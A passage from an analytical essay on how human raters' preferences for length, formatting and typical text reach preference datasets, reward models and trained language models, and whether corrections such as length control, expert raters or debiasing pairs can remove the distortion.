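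Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Small samples can produce shifts like these by chance. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people, most of them marketing and advertising professionals, to compare campaign ideas from 16 models. The rankings seemed to change among the youngest and oldest participants, but the paper warns that these groups supplied fewer than 200 evaluations each and that the changes may be sampling noise. People aged 18 to 24 made 192 evaluations, or about 24 per model, so each model's win rate has a margin of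 error of about ±20 points. That margin is large given that, across all participants, the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time. Ratings were broadly consistent among the larger groups, aged 25 to 64.

HUMAINE is much less susceptible to this problem. Each of its groups supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, or about 130 per model, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±9 points. An error of that size could still reorder closely matched models. But model ranks varied only about half as much across ethnic and political groups, which were of similar size, as across age groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole age effect.

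Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have ranked the models differently because they asked about different things. Bhat and colleagues gave everyone the same kinds of task and saw little difference between the larger age groups, though most of their participants came from one industry.

Neither study shows whether age affects the preference for length or formatting. HUMAINE's main results rank models and do not estimate how either feature influenced the votes. Its closest measure, "Communication Style & Presentation", combines tone, personality and the right amount of detail in one verdict. The ideas in *Creativity Benchmark* were plain text of under 50 words, so they could differ little in length or formatting. Older people might dislike Magistral Medium because it writes too much or too little, or for some other reason. HUMAINE's data are public, so a researcher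 could fit Arena's style regression separately for each age group.

Prolific employees wrote HUMAINE. The company sells access to research participants, so it has an interest in the conclusion that unrepresentative votes mislead. HUMAINE fairly criticizes Arena for relying on self-selected voters, but Prolific's participants also selected themselves. Unlike Arena, Prolific knows who its participants are, which makes reweighting possible.

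### Individual voters

Differences between individuals could be larger than differences between age groups. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, studied individual differences in an early set of Arena votes from 13,383 users. They ranked the models for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes and compared each ranking with the overall one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings were computed with Elo ratings and only 0.04 when they were computed with the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

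Much of this could be noise. The 115 users asked an average of 59 questions each and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. If every user had identical tastes and a model won 60% of its comparisons overall, it would win three or fewer out of six about 46% of the time, and many users' personal rankings would wrongly place it in the bottom half.

Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the average correlation differs from zero, but it would be more useful to compare it with the correlation that users with identical tastes would produce. To estimate the noise in the personal rankings, one could randomly split each user's votes into two halves and check how well the two resulting rankings agree. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is a reason for doubt, since both figures come from the same votes.

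The paper also reports that a user's topics and writing style help predict that user's rankings, which noise alone could not explain. But the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's design by its performance on the same 18, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they are.

People surely differ, and this may account for some of the disagreement between raters in earlier studies. But these rankings are of models, and a user who ranks them unusually does not necessarily have an unusual taste for length. Chevi and colleagues studied style directly by letting people adjust a model's answers along nine dimensions, and reported that the preferred settings varied with personality. The study had only ten participants, all aged 20 to 30 and living in the UK, so the link with personality is still a hypothesis, and the researchers themselves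 urge caution.

### Experiments repeated on national samples

Survey researchers have long worried about whether results from crowdworkers apply to everyone else. The most direct check is to run the same experiment on crowdworkers and on a representative sample. In *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples* (2018), Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix compared 27 experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on convenience samples, such as Mechanical Turk workers. The effects were usually similar, partly because they varied little between subgroups, so it mattered less who took part.

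This is encouraging for experiments that change one feature of an answer and hold the rest fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran such an experiment with participants in the US and UK and found that people favor structure. If the effect of structure varies as little between people as the effects in those surveys did, a national sample would probably favor it too.

The argument is weaker for raw vote shares, such as the 64% on AlpacaEval or the 87% in Hindi, because these also depend on the questions and on which models wrote the answers. A national sample judging different answers could give a very different figure even if its tastes were the same.

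There are also reasons to expect preferences about AI answers to vary more across populations than the effects in those experiments, which mostly concerned social and political attitudes. Crowdworkers probably read more chatbot answers than most people do, and someone who reads them all day may have learned to skim headings or to distrust them. Mechanical Turk has also changed since Coppock and colleagues' comparison; Xu and Malkin found evidence of widespread AI use there.

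The general public is often the wrong comparison for training data. Nvidia's labels, for example, came from contractors in many countries. A national sample could show what ordinary users prefer, but only running the experiment on those contractors would show whether they share the preference.

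## How rater preferences reach datasets and trained models

The fourth premise is that rater preferences reach preference datasets strongly enough to change the models that developers train on them. A preference must show up in the labels, a reward model must learn it from them, and training against that reward model must change what the language model writes. The preference can weaken or strengthen along the way. If raters prefer bullet points but both answers in every pair have them, the labels won't show that preference. If only a few pairs differ in bullet points, but the answer with bullet points wins every time, a reward model may learn to reward them consistently.

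### Finding preferences in the labels

Researchers usually look for preferences they already suspect, such as one for longer responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding preferences without researchers having to specify them in advance.

The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret its individual numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to reconstruct these differences from 32 features while using only about four per pair. This limit tends to make each feature represent one recognizable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

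A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two answers differ. To check the description, a second model applies it to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

Up to this point, the method has not used the raters' choices at all. It has found only the preferences that a dataset could record. The last step is a regression for each feature:

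logit P(A beats B) = a + b × feature + c × difference in word count

If b is positive, raters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature when the two answers were equally long. Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate, which is A's chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more. A change of 20 points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time, not 70%.

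The features seem to capture much of what raters respond to. In predicting choices, they improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a reward model trained on the full text did. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. At least one of the features active in a response pair matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

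Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a feature caused the raters' choices or just accompanied something else that did. This uncertainty matters more for deciding whether a preference is a bias than for the fourth premise, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, even one that did not influence the raters.

### What seven datasets contain

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. Raters across the datasets favored direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting.

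On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, so the more formatted answer won about 60% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, so the answer in paragraphs won only about a quarter of the time.

The LMArena figure may partly reflect quality. The regression has no term for which model wrote each answer, so if stronger models also use more markdown, the estimated effect of formatting includes some of the effect of their strength. In LMSYS's regression on votes from the same site, which does have such terms, formatting made little difference. That regression also included technical questions and estimated headers, lists and bold text separately. Differences in model strength can't be the explanation for Community Alignment, because a single model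 wrote all the candidate answers to each prompt. The answers still differed in content, since the model was instructed to express diverse values.

Community Alignment also records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much annotators differed. Annotators differed by far the most on paragraphs versus lists. Most favored lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This is better evidence that individuals differ in their taste for formatting than the personal Arena rankings, which compared models rather than styles. A reward model that scores a response the same way for every user will serve that 18% badly, even if it predicts the majority's preferences perfectly.

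Many other preferences conflict between datasets. The researchers had an AI model compare 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset and mark which answer in each pair showed more of each of 12 features. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. HH-RLHF's annotators also preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, but on LMArena, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset.

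Some of these conflicts come from how the labels were produced. The Reddit labels are upvotes on comments people wrote for one another, and a joke that gets upvotes in a thread isn't necessarily what someone wants from a chatbot. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a flippant answer is more likely to annoy people.

Developers often train on a mixture of datasets. Opposing preferences, such as those about jokes, may partly cancel out. The preference for structure is mostly consistent across these datasets, so mixing them would do little to weaken it.

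### How much longer the winners are

Movva and colleagues held length constant, so their main results don't show how strongly the labels favor longer answers. The broadest count, in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, covers 14 datasets, in which the preferred answers were generally longer. That paper is an earlier version of the one by Hu and colleagues, so the two are one piece of evidence.

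The researchers attribute the difference to human labeling, but their datasets don't support this well. Two of the 14 are versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. In another, GPT-4's answers replaced the original winners, and a reward model labeled a fourth. Several others are mixtures that overlap with the rest, so the 14 datasets are far from independent samples of human judgment.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues measure the difference in four datasets. Each cell compares the preferred answers with the others.

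| Dataset | Who chose | Average words | With a list | With bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors | 192 vs 160 | 38.8% vs 31.7% | 7.6% vs 4.5% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 vs 140 | 15.0% vs 10.8% | 2.4% vs 1.7% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 vs 175 | 34.5% vs 27.9% | 3.2% vs 2.6% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 vs 239 | 61.7% vs 50.0% | 42.8% vs 16.8% |

Winning answers on Arena were 20% longer on average than losing ones. Visitors showed almost no preference for emojis, which appeared in 0.73% of winning answers and 0.62% of losing ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis, although their abstract lists emojis among the biases of human evaluators. The conclusion fits the near-zero emoji coefficient in LMArena's own regression.

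Some datasets show little or no preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which the chosen answers were only about three words longer on average, and length alone could not predict which answer was chosen. In the sample of training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the shorter answer won slightly more often. Labels like these do little to teach a reward model to reward length for its own sake.

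When raters prefer longer answers, they may be choosing them for their content. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored pairs of long answers on nine qualities and used a regression to test which ones predicted human choices in a sample of 5,074 pairs. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors. But the regression didn't include length or formatting, and complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones, so completeness would probably have looked important even if readers just liked long answers.

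### From labels to a reward model

A reasonable preference can become a bias when a reward model learns it. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The annotators were probably not hostile to the subject, since 75% described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

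The same could happen with lists. Raters may have good reason to want an itinerary in bullet points, but a reward model trained on their choices might also reward bullet points in a letter of condolence. That depends partly on whether the training data contains enough letters of condolence.

Movva and colleagues showed that changing preference labels can change a reward model's behavior. Voters on Arena often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. A reward model trained on these votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its performance on other abilities changed by no more than the margin of error.

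The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the labels must have caused the change. The two Arena releases behind this dataset contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so 1,000 labels are probably a small share of the total. The experiment is about refusals, though, so it doesn't show whether a reward model learns formatting preferences as easily.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of formatting bias by adding a known bias to preference data. They first deleted every pair containing the format being tested, either bold text or lists, from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except that one used the format, and always labeled that answer the winner. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 other pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model should choose the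 formatted answer about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text | Chose the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The base dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

So few pairs were enough partly because every formatted answer in the training data won, and only the formatting could explain why. In ordinary data, many formatted answers lose and the answers usually differ in other ways too, so 500 pairs with a human preference for lists would probably have a much weaker effect. Because the experiment used artificial labels, it shows how easily a reward model can learn a consistent preference but doesn't measure how consistent human preferences are.

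A reward model trained on ordinary data can develop a very consistent preference. Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX, which was trained on the RLHFlow mixture. The mixture's figures imply that when only one of two answers had bold text, that answer won at least 58% of the time. In pairs that differed only in bold text, FsfairX chose the bold version 95.5% of the time.

The win rates don't show how large the reward for bold text is, so we can't conclude from them that the bias was greatly amplified. Suppose a reward model adds just 0.01 to the reward of any answer with bold text. If two answers are otherwise identical, the bold one will always score higher, giving a win rate of 100%. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.01 predicts that raters would choose the bold answer only 50.25% of the time. When the answers also differ in quality, such a small bonus would rarely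 change which one scores higher. To know how much a bias matters, we need to compare the bonus with the rewards for being correct or complete. The same caution applies to the finding that reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

Hu and colleagues had ten widely used reward models score the concise, ordinary and detailed answers that GPT-4 had written to the AlpacaEval prompts. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. But the detailed answers contained more information, so the scores may reflect content as much as length.

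### From a reward model to a trained model

In the ideal solution described earlier, a small bonus can have a large effect if λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is low. If a reward model overvalues every 100 words by 0.1, an answer with 200 extra words gets a bonus of 0.2. With λ at 0.1, that bonus raises the odds of the model giving this answer rather than an equally good shorter one by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

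Training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, so the actual change would be smaller. And if the starting model almost never uses bold text, multiplying that probability by seven still leaves bold text rare.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their artificial biases carried over into trained models. They mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. To make each pair, they had the language model write five answers to a prompt and kept the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest.

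The first language model they trained was a version of Llama 3 that already used lists and bold text heavily. DPO made it use both even more with every reward model they tried, including the one trained on data from which answers with lists or bold text had been removed. One possible reason is that that reward model favored detailed content, which this language model tends to write as a list.

They then compared ways of training a different version of Llama 3 that used less formatting to begin with. Ordinary DPO trains only on answers from the starting model, while iterative DPO uses new answers from the updated model in each round. Iterative DPO increased formatting considerably more than ordinary DPO, as did PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also scores new answers throughout training. This is probably because once a model begins to use more lists, its next round of answers contains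 more lists for the reward model to favor.

Because of limited resources, Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, with 8 billion parameters, and the biases they studied were deliberate. Larger models might respond differently.

Hu and colleagues studied Tülu 2, a model that other researchers had trained for ordinary use. They compared three sizes of it before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last two columns show how many points DPO added to the win rate, first against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and then against references of similar length.

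| Parameters | Words before DPO | Words after DPO | Gain, usual references | Gain, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 | 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 193 | 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 184 | 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

DPO made answers 39% to 45% longer, but 68% to 84% of the improvement in GPT-4's ratings remained when the references were of similar length. *A Long Way to Go* found that most of the improvement in reward came from length, but a change that raises a model's reward may not raise a separate judge's rating. Neither result shows whether readers found the extra words useful.

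### A preference for typical text

Length and lists are easy to count. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied a subtler preference, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favor conventional text even when it is no better. The researchers write the reward as

r = r_true + α log π_ref

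Here r_true is the answer's real worth, π_ref is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, would write it, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To see what this does to a trained model, we can put the reward into the ideal solution, in which an answer's final probability is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/λ). This assumes that training starts from the same base model. The result is

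π_ref × exp(r_true/λ) × exp((α/λ) log π_ref)

Since exp(k log x) is the same as x to the power k, the last part equals π_ref to the power α/λ. Combining it with the first π_ref gives

final probability ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/λ) × exp(r_true/λ)

Without the bias, the exponent would be 1, and equally good answers would keep their original proportions. A positive α makes the exponent larger, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

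Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α equals λ, the exponent is 2. The proportions become 0.6² to 0.4², or 0.36 to 0.16, so the trained model tells the first joke 69% of the time. With a large enough exponent, it would tell the first joke almost every time. This loss of variety is called mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether people had given the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more predictable under a base model.

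The winning answer tended to be the more predictable one. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. With the first model, an answer that was more predictable by one standard deviation won about 59% of the time. The researchers also compared winners and losers in four other datasets, using five smaller base models. In the two datasets with purely human labels, the winner was the more predictable answer in 52% to 61% of pairs.

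This is good evidence that raters prefer more typical answers, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organization and relevance, and a clearer answer may also be more predictable. The regression doesn't control for length or formatting either. Stock phrases and standard lists are easy to predict, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could reflect raters' preference for structure.

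The measured α also doesn't fit directly into the formula for the trained model, because the researchers estimated it using the average log probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Putting in 0.57 anyway, with λ at 0.1, gives an exponent of 6.7 and raises the first joke's share from 60% to 94%. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the bonus is a twentieth as large, so the exponent is about 1.3 and the share rises only to 63%.

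The effect can still be large when answers differ more in typicality. A typicality difference of one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs adds about 0.35 to the reward. In the ideal solution, that raises the odds of the more typical answer by a factor of about 33 when λ is 0.1, but only 1.4 when λ is 1. The bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured could therefore cause either severe or fairly mild collapse, depending on the answers and on how the developer trains the model.

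### Whether collapse is inevitable

Some kinds of training can avoid mode collapse. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same prompt matched, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means that the model's answers match each other twice as often as different people's answers do.

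On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After the researchers trained the models on enough real survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, some models were initially more varied than human programmers, and training moved those models towards the human level too.

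This doesn't refute the argument about typicality bias, because the models were learning to imitate examples. If the examples contain the full variety of human answers, adding more will bring a model's answers closer to that variety. In preference training, the model learns the bias towards typical answers from the labels, so adding more labels doesn't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the mechanisms that reduce variety in preference training persist as the preference data grows.

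Their results do show that a model can regain lost variety. In one earlier study they cite, RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety when models followed general instructions. In another, some families of models lost the most variety during imitation training, before any preference training began. Raters' taste for typical text is therefore one of several plausible causes of collapse.

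### What outsiders cannot see

All these studies used public datasets, and most of the models they trained or tested were small. The leading developers keep their preference data private. The preference for bullet points that a crowdworker showed in 2023 may have little influence on a current model if its developer hired different raters and gave them different instructions.

*Inside "Project Lily"* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to the documents, the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

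IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a later account of the investigation, says that contractors summarize what the user was trying to do, then critique several versions of the reply and rate them from one to seven. Another later account, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, says that reviewers are paid over $50 an hour and check replies for overused emojis, "AI-speak" and patronizing tones, but only flag obvious factual mistakes. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

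Unlike LMArena voters, these raters follow guidelines. If the guidelines tell them to mark down emojis, their ratings will reflect OpenAI's policy as well as their own taste. A developer could also use guidelines to counteract a preference for unnecessary length or formatting. But guidelines can also introduce an error that every rater shares, and changing them may make older and newer ratings conflict.

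The contractors also know more about the user than most raters do. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the person, which may help them judge how much detail that person would want. Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers, but outsiders know even less about what those reviewers look for.

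Higher pay and more context might reduce careless judgments, but raters may still favor longer or more structured answers. The expert lawyers in *JudgmentBench* still made choices that depended heavily on something that varied with answer length. OpenAI has not published the Project Lily ratings, so outsiders can't check whether its contractors have the same tendency or how much their ratings influence the finished model.

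## Whether the distortion can be removed

Collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove a bias that raters share, so the open question in the fifth premise is whether the known corrections also fail. The answer depends partly on where the distortion comes from.

| Source of the distortion | Example | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Who the raters are | Crowdworkers miss errors that an expert would catch | Recruit other raters, or reweight the existing ones |
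| The conditions they work under | A rater has five minutes to judge an essay | Allow more time and write better instructions |
| How developers combine and optimize the labels | The model always gives the answer that 51% of people prefer | Change the training method |

Developers can also leave data collection unchanged and correct the results statistically afterwards. This remedy takes the least work, because it requires no new raters and no explanation of why raters are biased.

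### Setting the length difference to zero

The standard example is AlpacaEval, where developers could raise a model's score just by telling it to give as much detail as possible. To prevent this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the GPT-4 judge's verdicts. In simplified form, it is

logit P(model wins) = model's strength + c × length difference + effect of the prompt

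They estimated c separately for each model and scaled the length difference so that very large gaps count for little more than large ones. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

The table shows the effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the reference answers.

| Instruction to the model | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
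|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Changing the instruction moved the original win rate by 41 points and the corrected one by only 10. The concise answers still did worse after the correction, perhaps because they left out useful information.

The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation shows that the correction brought an AI judge's rankings closer to human ones. It doesn't show that the correction removed a bias that people and AI judges share, because Arena's visitors also tend to choose longer answers.

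### When longer answers are better

The correction works badly when length and quality are correlated. In the earlier example, every extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the logit through bias and 0.3 through real quality, and the regression attributes all 0.4 to length. If a model's answers are 200 words longer than the reference answers and otherwise no better, an unbiased judge would prefer them 65% of the time and the biased judge 69%. Setting the length difference to zero removes all 0.8 from the logit and gives 50%, which increases the error from 4 points to 15.

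Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, which was appropriately low. But because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The penalty barely changed the win rates of models whose answers had not been altered.

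It would be safer to estimate the length bias from content-matched pairs and subtract only that. For human raters, the amount might be very small, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' crowdworkers showed practically no preference for the longer version when the content was roughly equal. If that result holds more widely, a regression that removes the entire length effect from human votes is mostly removing information about quality. The study was small, so it justifies caution about the correction but not abandoning it.

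Some biases are much easier to remove than length bias. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two biases in the resulting votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each to its regression. If Arena assigns models to the left and right at random, a model's side is unrelated to its quality, and the regression can remove that bias cleanly. It can't separate length from quality as cleanly, because length isn't assigned at random.

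A regression also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's regression had no terms for emojis and tone until Chen and colleagues added them in 2025, and none for side and company until May 2026. A correction that works for one task may not work for another. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search models, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

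### Surge AI and Arena

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang make Arena's case for statistical correction in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 analysis behind its style-controlled ranking. They argue that a model's score reflects both the content and the style of its answers, and that a regression can separate the two. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. They acknowledged that the analysis was observational and hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown.

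Surge AI, which sells expert labeling, argues that no statistical correction can turn careless votes into a rigorous evaluation. It re-judged 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate overstates how unreliable Arena's votes are. Two people tossing coins to choose between two answers would disagree 50% of the time, so a rate of 52% would make the votes no better than chance. Yet in July 2026 Arena reported that a reward model trained on votes up to the end of April closely reproduced the live ranking of models released later, with a correlation above 0.98. A model trained on random votes could not have done that. The result shows that visitors are consistent, not that they are right, since a steady preference for padding would be just as predictable. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who re-judged them or how it counted ties, so it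 is hard to know what the 52% measures.

Surge AI is also wrong that Arena has no quality control. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It also limits repeated prompts and discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. These filters probably catch bots and random clickers better than they catch sincere visitors who don't check facts.

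A more important problem with the argument is that random votes and biased votes have different effects. Suppose 80% of visitors click at random, and the other 20% read carefully and choose the better answer 60% of the time. The better answer still wins 52% of the votes. Arena would need about 25 times as many votes to detect its lead as it would if everyone read carefully, but it would eventually rank the models correctly. Now suppose the careless 80% choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the better answer is the shorter one. The better answer wins only 44% of the votes. Collecting more votes wouldn't correct the ranking, but a regression on length might.

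Surge AI has a point about errors that visitors don't notice, because neither remedy works on them. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. If two answers have the same length and formatting, and nobody checks the arithmetic, the votes contain no information about which answer is right. A regression that subtracts the effect of a feature can't recover a judgment that nobody made.

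In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. For a sample of comparisons, AI agents extract the claims that a web search could verify and estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and these results get a default weight of 25% in the ranking. Arena found that models' factuality scores had only a weak positive relationship with their voter scores, and that most of the models voters liked best did worse as the weight on factuality increased.

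The votes therefore leave out much of what matters about accuracy, but Arena could add the missing information without replacing its voters. However, the new score has its own problem with length, because it averages over claims. One false claim among five gives an average of about 80%, and one among 20 gives about 95%, so a long answer can reduce the effect of a serious error by adding trivial true claims.

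Surge AI's other main example is Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, that version ranked second, and the standard version that replaced it ranked 32nd. A developer can evidently climb many places by optimizing for these votes, although the two versions may have differed in more than style.

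Goedecke suggests that people fall for showy answers less often when they need an answer to get work done than when they are only comparing models. If so, Arena could improve its data by collecting more votes from people in the middle of a task. But Scale AI already collects votes during ordinary conversations, and longer responses won there too.

### Training a reward model to ignore the bias

For training, a developer needs a reward model that doesn't give too much weight to length. Dubois and colleagues describe earlier attempts to build one by training the model to predict an answer's length along with its reward, so that the final reward is uncorrelated with length. This has the same weakness as their own correction, because a good reward should be correlated with length if longer answers are better on average.

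A more recent approach is to change the training pairs. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) first built a test covering 12 kinds of bias, including length, attractive formatting, invented citations and a confident tone. They took human-labeled pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference and rewrote answers to add one of these features. A second model checked that the rewriting hadn't changed which answer was better.

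They then trained AI judges and reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had the distracting feature. A judge that relied on formatting would keep choosing the wrong answer and being corrected. The training reduced the biases and largely preserved the models' general ability to judge answers.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce known biases in a reward model without hiring new raters, but it does not show that the resulting model is unbiased. If the formatted answer always loses in these extra pairs, a model could learn to score formatting down even where it helps, as in a recipe. The model kept its general ability, which suggests that any such overcorrection was limited. The method also relies on the original human labels to identify the better answer, so if Nvidia's raters chose a bad answer for its looks, the extra training won't reveal the mistake. Like Arena's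 regression, the method covers only biases that someone has listed.

In an experiment with refusals, Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's safety score by reversing 1,000 labels, which is another sign that labels can be repaired. But they already knew that those labels were wrong. For length and formatting, the main difficulty is deciding which labels to reverse.

### Experts in place of crowdworkers

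Hiring experts is the obvious remedy if the distortion comes from who the raters are. The evidence suggests this helps more with overlooked factual errors than with the bias against short answers. In Wu and Aji's study, experts penalized factual errors much more heavily than crowdworkers did, but penalized short answers about as much as crowdworkers did.

Among other experts, the ResearchQA annotators favored longer answers and the SciArena researchers did not. Expertise helps people recognize a wrong answer, but there is little reason to think that it cures a taste for long ones. (A specialist may also want more detail than an ordinary user does, in which case labels from experts would push a model further towards long answers.)

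None of these studies trained one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels for the same pairs, which would show how much the choice of rater affects the resulting model. Surge AI's 500 votes show only that its judges disagreed with visitors.

### Time limits and instructions

Even good raters may do poor work if they have too little time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had jobs that set an average time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Some workers said they lost pay if they went over the limit.

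Almost half the workers (46%) also said that at least several times a week they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. In interviews, workers complained of instructions that changed repeatedly or didn't cover the cases they had to judge. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of all unusable work. The report also found that 86% considered the metrics unclear, but that figure is about what workers must do to keep their jobs, not how to rate an answer.

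The respondents volunteered through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. They included content writers and search raters as well as people who compare AI answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on over 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that Outlier mostly doesn't pay its workers for time in training and meetings. That gives them a reason to skim the instructions.

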